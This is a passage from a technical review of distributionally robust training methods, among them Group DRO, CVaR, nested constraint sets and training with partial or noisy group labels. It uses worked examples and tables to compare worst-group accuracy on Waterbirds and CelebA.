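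| Watermark | 3.2 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Background | 1.7 | −0.5 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Both | −2.7 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Without any correction, the classifier gets birds on a misleading background right, because the bird and the watermark together outweigh the background. The watermark is a real shortcut, but when the developer corrects for it, the bird alone is not enough to outweigh the background, and the classifier gets these images wrong.

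In the bottom row, however, every shortcut misleads, so a correction can only help and the total never falls. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy therefore can't fall in this model, even though accuracy on other groups can. The table also shows that a partial correction may be enough. Correcting the background makes every total positive, because the bird's strength of 2.4 exceeds the watermark's 2.2. A developer is much better off if the data record the stronger shortcut rather than the weaker one.

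Alavi corrects for a shortcut by editing the images so that the shortcut appears at random. In this model, giving equal weight to every combination of label and known shortcut has the same effect, because the other features are independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label. Real data may not meet this condition.

Alavi used AI tools to draft the proofs, so the numerical checks matter. In simulations, accuracy changed in the predicted direction in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Alavi then trained an image network on birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, with watermarks on some of the images. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with no correction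 to 85.8% with the watermark corrected, 93.4% with the background corrected and 98.2% with both.

The damage was much larger in an experiment that added eight artificial shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs. Correcting for four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were misleading. This is close to a worst case, because the network was trained from scratch and the shortcuts were easier to use than the animals' appearance. An incomplete correction did less damage. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples in the simulations, 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

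A developer can miss all of this by testing only for the known shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that such a test doesn't show whether the model uses features relevant to the task.

### The intersection of the two sets

Group DRO can also overlook a hidden group because it averages over each known group. In the example with four cells, suppose the data record attribute A but not B. The model's error rate is 8.75% on A1 and 22.5% on A2, so the adversary puts all the weight on A2. A1B2 gets no weight despite its 20% error rate, because the easier A1B1 is three times as large and keeps the average for A1 low.

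For this setting, Gupta and colleagues use the intersection of the Group DRO set for the known groups and a χ² ball. They include the ball to control performance on the unknown groups. But every weighting in the intersection is also in the Group DRO set, so it gives all members of a known group the same weight. The adversary still can't give A2B2 more weight than the rest of A2.

In the example, the adversary can choose only the share $s$ of the total weight that goes to A2. Its ordinary share is 0.2, and the χ² distance from equal weights is

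$$\frac12\left[\frac{(s-0.2)^2}{0.2}+\frac{(s-0.2)^2}{0.8}\right]=3.125\,(s-0.2)^2 .$$

With a radius of 0.5, $s$ can be at most 0.6. The worst weighted error is then $0.4\times8.75\%+0.6\times22.5\%=17.0\%$, which is lower than the 22.5% for Group DRO. For a radius $\rho$, the worst weighted error is $11.5\%+5.5\%\times\sqrt{2\rho}$ until $\rho$ reaches 2, where the ball contains A2 and has no further effect. Changing the radius therefore only moves the result between ERM and Group DRO.

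The intersection can't add a guarantee for any hidden group, because it takes weightings away from the adversary. At a radius of 0.5, it even loses the guarantee for A2, a known group. Elsewhere in the paper, Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend intersecting the Group DRO and CVaR sets for someone who wants both fairness to known groups and a low loss on the worst examples. Both suggestions are mistaken, because protecting more groups requires a larger constraint set, and an intersection can't be larger than either of the sets it combines.

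The result changes if the Group DRO set contains only the separate group distributions, as in Gupta and colleagues' definition. The intersection of this set with a ball of radius 0.5 contains only the distribution of A1, so the worst weighted error is 8.75%, lower than the average error. A learner facing this adversary would ignore A2. For a radius below 0.125, the intersection is empty.

It is unclear whether the experiments used the literal intersection. The paper gives an update rule for Group DRO, which keeps the weights equal within each group, but none for the intersection. The code that Gupta and colleagues released may implement a different set from the one in the text, so the objection applies to the published definition but not necessarily to the trained models.

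One experiment with artificial data fits the literal reading. The known groups were five clusters of points, and the hidden groups were the two classes. The table gives the error rates in percent for the paper's two boosting algorithms:

| Constraint set | Worst cluster, two algorithms | Worse class, two algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| χ² ball | 13.3 and 13.4 | 5.9 and 5.1 |
| Group DRO | 10.3 and 10.0 | 5.7 and 7.5 |
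| Intersection | 10.3 and 10.6 | 5.5 and 6.1 |

ERM had an error of 22.9% on the worst cluster and 5.7% on the worse class. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the intersection significantly improves performance on both known and unknown groups. On the classes, however, one algorithm beat ERM by 0.2 percentage points, which is about one mistake with 1,000 test examples, and the other did worse than ERM by 0.4 percentage points.

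The test is also too easy because each cluster belongs to a single class, which makes each class a mixture of known groups that Group DRO already protects. The problem is harder when a hidden attribute divides the known groups. In the COMPAS experiment, which tested this with race known and sex hidden, the intersection's worst-group error was within 0.4 points of Group DRO's.

Limiting Group DRO can still be sensible for another reason. Oren and colleagues introduced such a limit in 2019 as topic CVaR, for language models that must handle texts on different topics. As *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) explains, the constraint caps the share of each group relative to its share of the training data. If group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$, the adversary may raise it to at most $p_k/\alpha$:

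$$q_k\le\frac{p_k}{\alpha}\quad\text{for every } k .$$

This set is the intersection of the Group DRO and CVaR sets. With equal weights inside a group of $n_k=p_kn$ examples, the CVaR cap $q_k/n_k\le1/(\alpha n)$ becomes the inequality above. In the example, α = 1/3 lets the adversary triple the share of A2 from 20% to 60%, which again gives 17.0%.

A developer might choose topic CVaR because a future in which everyone belongs to a rare group is implausible. Its cap keeps a tiny group from dominating training. The cap may also reduce the Whac-A-Mole effect, since an incomplete correction did less damage in Alavi's simulations. But these benefits come from correcting less for the known attribute, so a hidden group gains only if the full correction would have hurt it.

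### The union

With the union, the adversary may choose a weighting from either set, so the worst weighted loss is the larger of the two sets' worst losses. In the example, this is 43.4%, the value for the χ² ball. In each training step, the developer computes both losses and updates the model to reduce the larger one.

The union keeps the guarantees of both sets. With a radius of 0.5, it protects the known groups and every hidden group that makes up at least half of the data. This is useful when a known group is small and the developer doesn't want a ball large enough to contain it.

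But the union doesn't use the known groups to narrow the search for hidden ones. Protecting A2B2 still takes a radius of 9.5, the same as when A is unknown, and the worst weighted error is again 100%. At that radius, the ball already contains A1 and A2, so the Group DRO set adds nothing to the union.

### Nested sets

A nested set lets the adversary change how common each known group is and also reweight the examples inside it. If $V_k$ contains the permitted weightings of the examples in group $k$, the full set and its worst weighted loss are

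$$W=\Big\{\sum_k q_kv_k:\ q_k\ge0,\ \sum_kq_k=1,\ v_k\in V_k\Big\},\qquad
R_W(\theta)=\max_k\ \max_{v\in V_k}\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i .$$

The calculation finds the worst weighted loss within each known group, then takes the largest of these losses. If every $V_k$ contains only equal weights, this is ordinary Group DRO.

Suppose each $V_k$ is a χ² ball of radius 0.5 around equal weights within the group. The mean error in A2 is 0.225, so its worst weighted error is $0.225+\sqrt{0.225\times0.775}=0.643$. The same calculation gives 37.0% for A1, so the result for the nested set is the larger value, 64.3%.

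That happens to exceed the 60% error in A2B2, but a radius of 0.5 doesn't guarantee it. A ball of that radius protects only subgroups that make up at least half of their known group, and A2B2 makes up a quarter of A2. Protecting A2B2 requires a radius of 1.5, compared with 9.5 for a single ball over the whole dataset, where A2B2 makes up 5%.

CVaR gives a tighter bound on the error rate in A2B2. That group has 50 members, and the worst 50 examples in A2 include all 45 of A2's mistakes, so the bound is 90%. Without attribute A, the bound is 100%. The true error rate is 60%, 30 points below the CVaR bound, because attribute B is hidden and the adversary can combine the 15 mistakes in A2B1 with the 30 in A2B2.

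| Constraint set | Worst weighted error | Known groups protected | Cells protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, ρ = 0.5 | 17.0% | A1 | None |
| Group DRO on A | 22.5% | A1 and A2 | None |
| Union, ρ = 0.5 | 43.4% | A1 and A2 | A1B1 |
| Nested χ², ρ = 0.5 | 64.3% | A1 and A2 | A1B1 and A2B1 |
| Nested CVaR, worst quarter of each group | 90.0% | A1 and A2 | All four |
| Nested χ², ρ = 1.5 | 94.8% | A1 and A2 | All four |
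| CVaR without A, α = 0.05 | 100% | A1 and A2 | All four |

The 90% also depends on knowing that each cell makes up at least a quarter of its known group, which lets the developer protect all four cells by considering the worst quarter of A1 and of A2. A developer who knew only that every cell has at least 50 members would have to consider the worst 50 examples in each known group. All 50 in A1 can be mistakes, so the overall bound returns to 100%, although the bound for hidden groups inside A2 stays at 90%.

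Nested sets can also protect a hidden group that spans several known groups. For example, the people with B2 are split between the cells A1B2 and A2B2. Their average loss can't exceed the larger of the two cells' average losses, so a set that protects both cells protects B2.

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* proposes group-conditional DRO because Group DRO can fail when the known groups don't match the shortcuts in the data. In this nested method, the adversary reweights examples within groups as well as the groups themselves.

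The Group DRO algorithm needs only a small change to become nested. For CVaR, the nested version draws a batch from the chosen group in each round instead of a single example. It then uses the average loss on the worst quarter of the batch to update both the group's weight and the model.

In a made-up case, a batch of four examples from group C has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.2, and a batch of four from group D has a loss of 0.8 on every example. Group DRO compares the averages, 0.7 and 0.8, and favours D. The nested version compares 2.2 with 0.8 and favours C, where one example in four may belong to a hidden group that the model handles badly.

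The loss of 2.2 could also come from a wrong label, so knowing A doesn't remove the outlier problem. The batches also have to be large enough, since the worst quarter of four examples is a single example.

### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

Only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, so many kinds of waterbird and landscape will be missing from that group, and reweighting can't add them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, by Jo, Kim and Chae, addresses this with a nested set in which the adversary moves examples within a group instead of changing their weights.

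The adversary moves the examples in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers $z(x)$ that the last layer uses to make its prediction. Each example in group $k$ may move by a distance of at most $\epsilon_k$, and its label stays the same. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_kq_k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\epsilon_k}\ell(z',y)\Big],$$

where $\ell(z',y)$ is the loss of the last layer's prediction from $z'$. Jo and colleagues prove that this objective is at least as high as the worst-case risk over their constraint set, so minimizing it is a cautious approach.

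They set $\epsilon_k=\epsilon/\sqrt{n_k}$, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples in the group, so examples in small groups can move further. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land can move 7.9 times as far as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The size correction of Sagawa and colleagues is also inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, but it only adds a constant to the group's loss, whereas moving the examples also changes what the model learns from each one.

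Each training round follows Group DRO, except that the adversary first moves the example by taking one gradient step that increases its loss. If the step goes further than $\epsilon_k$, the algorithm brings the point back to the edge of the permitted region. The algorithm then uses the loss at the new point to update the group's weight and the model.

With two classes, the last layer is a vector $w$, and the margin $m$ is the score for the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The worst move lowers the margin to $m-\epsilon_k\|w\|$. If $m=1$, $\|w\|=2$ and $\epsilon_k=0.3$, the margin falls to 0.4 and the logistic loss rises from 0.31 to 0.51.

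This set protects a hidden group only if the other examples with the same known attribute lie close to it. To turn A2 into A2B2, the adversary would have to move each of the 150 examples in A2B1 to the position of an example in A2B2 within the permitted distance. The two cells are likely to be far apart when the network represents the hidden attribute clearly, as it often will for a shortcut. A small radius then allows slight variations of the training examples but not a large change in how common the hidden group is.

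Jo and colleagues test their method by splitting the data so that the minority group differs between training and test. They report that existing methods fail badly, while theirs remains accurate. These tests concern changes within a known minority group, so they support the method's main purpose more directly than they support any claim about hidden attributes.

### Learning the radii from validation data

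A developer who uses such a set still has to choose the radii. With four groups and five candidate values for each radius, trying every combination would take 625 training runs. Jo and colleagues avoid this by tuning a single number, $\epsilon$, but then the radii depend only on group size, even if a large group varies more than a small one.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, let training choose the radii. A bilevel problem is an optimization problem with another one inside it. Here the inner problem fits the last layer $W$ to the training data, with fixed radii and a fixed representation. The outer problem adjusts the radii and the representation to reduce the worst-group loss on validation data. Leaving out the penalties on large parameters, the method solves

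$$\min_{\theta,\eta,\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_K}\ \max_p\ \sum_kp_k\,L_k^{\text{val}}(W^*;\theta),$$
$$W^*\in\arg\min_W\ \max_q\left\{\sum_kq_k\,L_k^{\text{train},\epsilon_k}(W;\theta)-\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_k\Big(q_k-\frac1K\Big)^2\right\}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network below the last layer, $p$ and $q$ are group weights, and $L_k^{\text{train},\epsilon_k}$ is the training loss after the adversary has moved the examples. A larger $\eta$ makes the inner problem favour equal group weights more strongly. With $\eta=0$ the adversary can put all the weight on the worst group, and with a very large $\eta$ the groups count almost equally.

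Shen and colleagues solve the inner and outer problems together. For any $W$ and $q$, they calculate the highest inner objective that an adversary could reach against that $W$ and the lowest that a learner could reach against that $q$. The first minus the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $W$ and $q$ solve the inner problem. The algorithm minimizes the validation loss plus a multiple of this difference, so it doesn't need a complete training run for every choice of radii.

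Shen and colleagues also criticise Jo and colleagues for taking only one gradient step to find the worst position of each example. With two classes, the step has the right direction, because the loss always rises fastest along the same line, but it can be far too short. If $\|w\|=2$ and the step size is 1, an example with a margin of 5 moves by only 0.013, even if the radius is 0.3. For the logistic loss and another common loss for two classes, Shen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that they can calculate the worst case exactly. For more than two classes, their reformulation gives only an upper bound.

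They report large improvements in worst-group performance when the proportions of the groups and the data within them both change. However, the method relies more heavily on the validation data, because the outer problem uses them to fit most of the network as well as to choose a few settings. The network may therefore memorize a small validation group, and the developer needs separate data for an unbiased estimate of the final model's accuracy. Shen and colleagues prove that learning the radii has guarantees comparable to an exhaustive search, but the version of this result in the main text leaves out the representation.

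The inner and outer problems use the same groups, so a hidden attribute has no direct influence on the radii. If the validation data include an attribute that the training data lack, a natural extension would use the finer groups in the outer problem. The radii would then adapt to the groups used to evaluate the model, while the inner problem would still need only the known attribute.

Shen and colleagues give a version for training data in which most examples lack a group label. A second model estimates the probability that each unlabelled example belongs to each group, and the example counts towards each group's loss in proportion to that probability. The outer problem trains this second model to lower the classifier's worst-group loss on validation data, so its group predictions needn't be accurate. A penalty keeps the predicted group sizes close to those among the labelled examples, which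 helps only if the labelled examples are representative.

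## Training when only some examples have group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. If the data record sex for only one person in ten, the simplest option is to train on that tenth. Lokhande and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds with labels for 508 of the 4,795 training images, only 5 of them from the smallest group. Accuracy on the minority group was 44%, compared with 60% for ERM trained on all the images.

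The images without group labels are therefore worth keeping. A developer can train for the worst possible assignment of the missing group labels, predict those labels, or train most of the network without group labels and use the group-labelled examples to train only the last layer.

### Preparing for the worst assignment

In Worst-off DRO, the method of Lokhande and colleagues, the adversary chooses the missing group labels as well as the group weights. Let $g_{ij}$ be the fraction of example $i$ that he assigns to group $j$. The first $K$ of the $n$ examples have known labels $g_i^*$, and $\bar p_j$ is an estimate of the share of group $j$. The adversary may choose any assignment in the set

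$$\mathcal C=\Big\{g:\ g_{ij}\ge0,\ \sum_j g_{ij}=1,\ g_{i,g_i^*}=1\ \text{for } i\le K,\ \Big|\frac1n\sum_i g_{ij}-\bar p_j\Big|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } j\Big\}.$$

He must respect the known labels and keep each group's share within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the estimate. The learner then solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\mathcal C}\ \max_j\ \frac{\sum_i g_{ij}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_{ij}} .$$

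If the true assignment lies in $\mathcal C$, the adversary can choose it, so the worst-off loss is at least the Group DRO loss for every model. A low worst-off loss therefore guarantees a low training loss on every true group. But a model that minimizes the worst-off loss may not minimize the Group DRO loss, although Lokhande and colleagues write that it does.

The earlier batch can illustrate what the shares add. Its losses were 2.4, 1.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the true group B consists of the examples with losses 1.4, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and group A consists of the other six. The developer knows only that the example with a loss of 0.8 belongs to B and that one of the examples with a loss of 0.1 belongs to A.

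| What the developer knows | Highest possible loss for A | Highest possible loss for B | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Also the shares, within 10 points | 0.96 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Also the exact shares | 0.85 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Also that the example with a loss of 2.4 is in A | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| All ten labels | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With only the two labels, the adversary maximizes B's average loss by adding just the example with a loss of 2.4. When the exact group shares are also known, B must contain four examples, so the adversary must also add those with losses of 1.4 and 0.5. Also labeling the example with the highest loss removes most of the remaining gap.

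The groups' real shares have to come from the labelled examples or from outside information. If labels are missing completely at random, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an estimated share. Lokhande and colleagues apply it to one group at a time. With 508 labels, covering all four Waterbirds groups with 95% confidence requires a tolerance of about 7 percentage points, which is much larger than the 1.2% share of waterbirds on land. The standard error for that group's share is about 0.5 points, so an inequality that accounts for the group's rarity would allow a much smaller tolerance.

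The constraint set also leaves out the class label, which every training example has. A landbird can't belong to the group of waterbirds on land, but both the published definition and the solver code in the paper allow the adversary to put it there. Ruling out such assignments would tighten the bound without any new labels.

Worst-off DRO recovered only a small part of the improvement that full labels provide. On Waterbirds, it reached 65% on the minority group, the same as a DRO method that used no group labels in training, while Group DRO with all labels reached 83%. On CelebA, with 8,030 labelled training images, it reached 49%, compared with 45% for ERM and 80% for full labels. *BARACK* suggests that the bound may be quite loose, and small batches probably contribute to this. The algorithm solves for the worst assignment within each batch of 128 images, where a group with a 1.2% share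 is assigned only one or two images. The adversary can choose outliers for that group, as in CVaR.

Lokhande and colleagues avoid predicting group labels because a prediction could misrepresent someone's race or sex or, if correct, reveal what that person chose to withhold.

### Predicting the missing labels

*BARACK* trains a classifier on the examples that have group labels and uses it to predict the missing ones. It then runs Group DRO on the whole dataset with both the true and the predicted group labels. The group classifier also receives the class label, so for a photograph of a blond person it only has to distinguish blond men from blond women. Without this input, the final model's worst-group accuracy often fell by 10 points or more.

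The table gives the final worst-group accuracy in percent for different numbers of labelled training examples per group:

| Labels per group | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 60.6 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 83.0 | 81.1 |
| 16 | 86.9 | 83.0 |
| 32 | 89.6 | 83.8 |
| 64 | – | 84.3 |
| All | 90.9 | 89.3 |

The method uses the same number of labels again for validation, so 32 labels per group means 256 in total. These counts don't include the extra labeling needed to find the rare examples. To find 32 blond men in random CelebA images, someone would have to label about 3,750 images. The class labels already identify blond people, and searching only among them reduces the number to about 560.

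The paper's guarantee depends on how often the group classifier is wrong. If it errs on at most a fraction $r$ of each group and the rarest group has share $q$, the final worst-group loss exceeds the best possible value by at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac rq+\frac1{\sqrt{qn}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The error rate is divided by $q$ because even a small fraction of a large group can outnumber a small one. On CelebA with 32 labels per group, the classifier recognised 85.9% of its worst group, so $r/q$ is about 17. The losses in the theorem are bounded, so it guarantees nothing at that value.

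The method may work anyway because many of the classifier's mistakes are harmless. In the earlier case of 1,000 minority examples out of 100,000, the predicted minority group also contains 1,980 majority examples. If the model misclassifies 40% of the minority and 5% of the majority, and the misplaced examples are typical of the majority, it misclassifies 16.7% of the predicted group. Group DRO still gives this group more weight because its loss is unusually high. The result could be much worse if the classifier missed the minority examples that the model is most likely to get wrong.

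*BARACK* tests this by flipping true group labels at random to match the classifier's error rates. In most settings, group DRO performed about as well with these labels as with the classifier's predictions. On a digit dataset with few labels, it performed worse with the predictions.

Examples without group labels can also help train the group classifier. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also trains the classifier on examples whose attribute it predicts with high confidence, treating each prediction as the true label. The classifier becomes confident about common groups first, so this can reinforce its bias against rare ones.

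They measured the problem on CelebA with 5% of the validation labels, 993 images that include 8 blond men. With one confidence threshold for all groups, predicted blond men made up 0.68% of the unlabelled examples used in training. The classifier recognised 67.8% of blond men as men, slightly below the 68.7% it reached without any unlabelled examples. They addressed this by setting a separate threshold for each group so that the groups contributed about equally. Predicted blond men then made up 29.5% of the unlabelled examples used, and the classifier recognised 75.7% of blond men as men.

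Group DRO with the resulting labels reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 88.5% when Nam and colleagues used all 182,637 training and validation labels. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 76.5% with 4,123 labels and 76.6% with all 288,637. On Waterbirds, it was 87.1% with 5% of the validation labels and 89.2% with all labels. The Waterbirds validation set contains more of the rare groups than the training set, so an equally large random sample of training images would be less useful.

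### Keeping the predictions as probabilities

Suppose that a classifier gives each of ten waterbird images a 30% chance of showing a land background. Assigning every image to its likelier group puts all ten in the water group, although about three probably belong on land. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, instead count 30% of each image towards the land group and 70% towards the water group. If $Q_{ig}$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, their method minimizes

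$$\max_g\left\{\frac1{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}.$$

The second term is the size correction from Group DRO, with the group's expected size in place of its actual size. If each $Q_{ig}$ equals the true probability of the group given the input and class, then the expected total loss of the group is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i \mathbf 1\{i\in g\}\,\ell_i\ \Big|\ x,y\Big]=\sum_iQ_{ig}\,\ell_i ,$$

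because the loss depends only on the input and the class. The estimate is therefore right on average even when nobody could tell the groups apart with certainty. *BARACK* proves a related result for group labels drawn at random from the true probabilities. A network trained on a few dozen labels may give poor probabilities, though, and the equation doesn't hold for those.

With 5% of the validation labels, using group probabilities instead of hard labels raised worst-group accuracy from 87.5% to 89.2% on Waterbirds and from 87.5% to 89.4% on CelebA. Group DRO with every label reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. The 0.7-point lead of probabilities over full labels on CelebA is well within the variation between runs. Probabilities beat hard labels in nine of Ghosal and Li's ten comparisons and tied in the other, although the paper reports that they won in all cases.

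They also estimated the probabilities without any group-labelled examples and still reached 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. Backgrounds and sex are apparently easy to recognise in these photographs. Attributes that take expert knowledge to recognise, such as tumour subtypes, may need many more labels.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), refits only the last layer of an ERM network, so the training set needs no group labels. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) describes DFR as balancing the group-labelled data by discarding examples from the larger groups, and penalizing the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which pushes many parameters to zero.

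Few labels can be enough because the last layer is small. In a ResNet-50 with two classes, it has about 4,000 of the network's more than 23 million parameters. Retraining the last layer can only change how the network combines existing features, so the method relies on ERM having learned features of the bird as well as the background.

Balancing also trains on few of the labelled images. The 5% sample of CelebA's validation set contains 8 blond men, so the whole set of 19,867 images should contain roughly 160 to 180. A dataset balanced across the four groups would then have at most about 720 images, and the other labels would serve only to find images from the rarest group. Balancing the 5% sample would leave 32 images. Methods that predict group labels have an advantage with so few labels because they can still train on the unlabelled images.

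The next table compares each method's worst-group accuracy, in percent, with that of Group DRO trained with all the group labels. The DFR row comes from the published results collected in *ProME*, and the other rows come from each method's own paper.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, partial / all | CelebA, partial / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off DRO | 508 and 8,030 in training, plus validation | 65 / 83 | 49 / 80 |
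| *BARACK* | 32 per group in training and in validation | 89.6 / 90.9 | 83.8 / 89.3 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 5% of the validation set | 87.1 / 89.2 | 86.7 / 88.5 |
| Probabilistic Group DRO | 5% of the validation set | 89.2 / 90.7 | 89.4 / 88.7 |
| DFR | Whole validation set | 92.9 / 91.4 | 88.3 / 88.9 |

Worst-off DRO looks especially weak here partly because Lokhande and colleagues selected settings with high average accuracy before comparing results on the minority group. This probably also lowered their results with full labels. Even so, Worst-off DRO closed only 11% of the gap between ERM and full labels on CelebA, while *BARACK* closed 89% of the corresponding gap with far fewer labels.

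### When the labels contain errors

Balancing the groups works badly if many group labels are wrong. Stromberg and colleagues study this in a simplified model with two classes, two backgrounds and unlimited data. Each background label is flipped with probability $p$, while the class labels stay correct. They prove that discarding examples and reweighting them give the same worst-group accuracy, which falls smoothly to that of ERM as $p$ approaches one half.

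Suppose that each of two minority groups makes up 2% of the data and each majority group 48%. Their formulas then give the following results:

| Flipped background labels | Examples labelled as minority that really are | True share of each minority group after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 5% | 44% | 11% |
| 10% | 27% | 7% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% |

With 5% of the group labels flipped, most examples labelled as minority come from the majority, and balancing gives each mislabelled example as much weight as a true minority example.

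Group DRO can partly compensate for this by giving the contaminated groups more than half the total weight. If it split all the weight equally between the two groups labelled as minority, each true minority group would have a 22% share with 5% flips, close to the 25% that correct labels give. This may help explain why *BARACK* worked with fairly inaccurate predictions.

Stromberg and colleagues propose regularized annotation of domains (RAD), which ignores the recorded group labels during training. RAD first trains a last layer on the unbalanced data with a penalty strong enough that the layer should keep only the shortcut. It treats the examples this layer misclassifies as minority examples and gives them extra weight when training a new last layer. RAD resembles JTT but needs only the network's final representation. Stromberg and colleagues report that it beats methods that use the recorded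 group labels on several datasets when only 5% of those labels are wrong in the training data. They still assume a small set with correct group labels for choosing the settings.

A developer who wants to keep using the recorded labels can choose a cautious set instead. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) assumes a known limit $\gamma_j$ on the fraction of true members of group $j$ that have the wrong label. If the recorded group is also as large as the true one, the two groups differ in at most a fraction $\gamma_j$ of their members. The adversary may then replace that fraction of the recorded group with harder examples. For error rates, this gives

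$$R_j\le \hat R_j+\gamma_j ,$$

where $\hat R_j$ is the error rate on the recorded group. An error rate of 20% with $\gamma_j=0.1$ means a true rate of at most 30%. The condition on size matters. In the case with 2,980 examples labelled as minority, the labels miss none of the 1,000 true members, so $\gamma_j=0$, yet two thirds of the recorded group are majority examples.

### Labelling more examples or using a cautious set

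The evidence favours predicting the missing labels when the attribute is visible in the input and the developer is allowed to infer it. A few dozen labels per group are a reasonable start if the developer searches for the rare groups within the right class. The developer should then use held-out labels to check how many examples in the predicted minority group belong there, since a group classifier can have high overall accuracy even when much of that group is mislabelled.

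Adding further group labels sometimes helps only slightly, and using unlabelled images can help almost as much as adding labels. On CelebA, doubling the number of labels per group from 32 to 64 raised the accuracy of *BARACK* by only 0.5 points. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which aeroplanes were rare, training the group classifier on unlabelled images as well raised final worst-group accuracy from 90.4% to 94.0% with 8 labels per group. Using 32 labels per group without the unlabelled images gave 94.5%.

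A cautious set is better when privacy rules out predicting the attribute, or when the input contains too little information about it. It is also useful for checking a model trained another way. As long as the set contains the true assignment, the true worst-group training loss can't exceed the worst-off loss, so if the worst-off loss is acceptable, the true one is too. If the worst-off loss is too high, labelling the examples with the highest losses will probably tighten the bound fastest, as in the batch of ten. Those examples aren't a random sample, so the developer should keep estimating the group shares from examples chosen for labelling at random.

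## Selecting and checking a model

Training usually produces many versions of a model, saved at different epochs or trained with different settings, and the developer has to pick one. Zhai and colleagues trained CVaR with DORO on CelebA without group labels and saved the model after each of 30 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was 72.2% when they used a group-labelled validation set to choose the epoch, and 45.4% when they chose the epoch with the highest average accuracy. The training was the same in both cases, so the 27-point difference comes from whether the developer had group labels at validation.

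A method can train without group labels and still depend on them for tuning. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that this is true of Just Train Twice (JTT) and Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples. Researchers nonetheless often call both methods group-agnostic.

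### Choosing an epoch without group labels

Zhai and colleagues tried three selection rules that need no group labels. The first picks the epoch with the highest average accuracy on the validation set. The second picks the epoch with the lowest CVaR loss on that set, and the third does the same after trimming the highest losses, as DORO does. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA in percent. All four DRO methods used α = 0.2, so some results differ from those obtained with separately tuned values of α.

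| Method | Group labels | Average accuracy | CVaR loss | Trimmed CVaR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

ERM did best under each of the three label-free rules, so a developer without group labels would have gained nothing from the other methods. Zhai and colleagues say that none of the rules is satisfactory and leave the problem open.

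The CVaR rules can fail because the CVaR loss is only an upper bound on the worst-group loss. Suppose one version of a model has a CVaR loss of 1.0 and a worst-group loss of 0.9, and another has losses of 1.2 and 0.5. A CVaR rule picks the first version, although the second does much better on its worst group.

Zhai and colleagues also argue that, without an assumption about the groups, no selection rule can be provably better than picking the model with the highest average accuracy. For any model that another rule picks, one can define a group that contains as many of that model's mistakes as possible, and the model with the highest average accuracy does no worse on that group. A useful rule therefore needs a guess about where the neglected groups are.

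### Worst-class accuracy

One such guess is that a neglected group lowers the accuracy of its class. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with SubpopBench, a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models.

"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" compared methods in three settings: with group labels for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither. Without group labels, methods that need groups used classes instead, so Group DRO minimized the loss of the worst class. Model selection likewise used worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, instead of worst-group accuracy.

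Yang and colleagues used each rule to decide when to stop training. The next table shows how many points lower the resulting worst-group accuracy was than at the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, and calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy.

| Selection rule | Average over 12 datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | Waterbirds |
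|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
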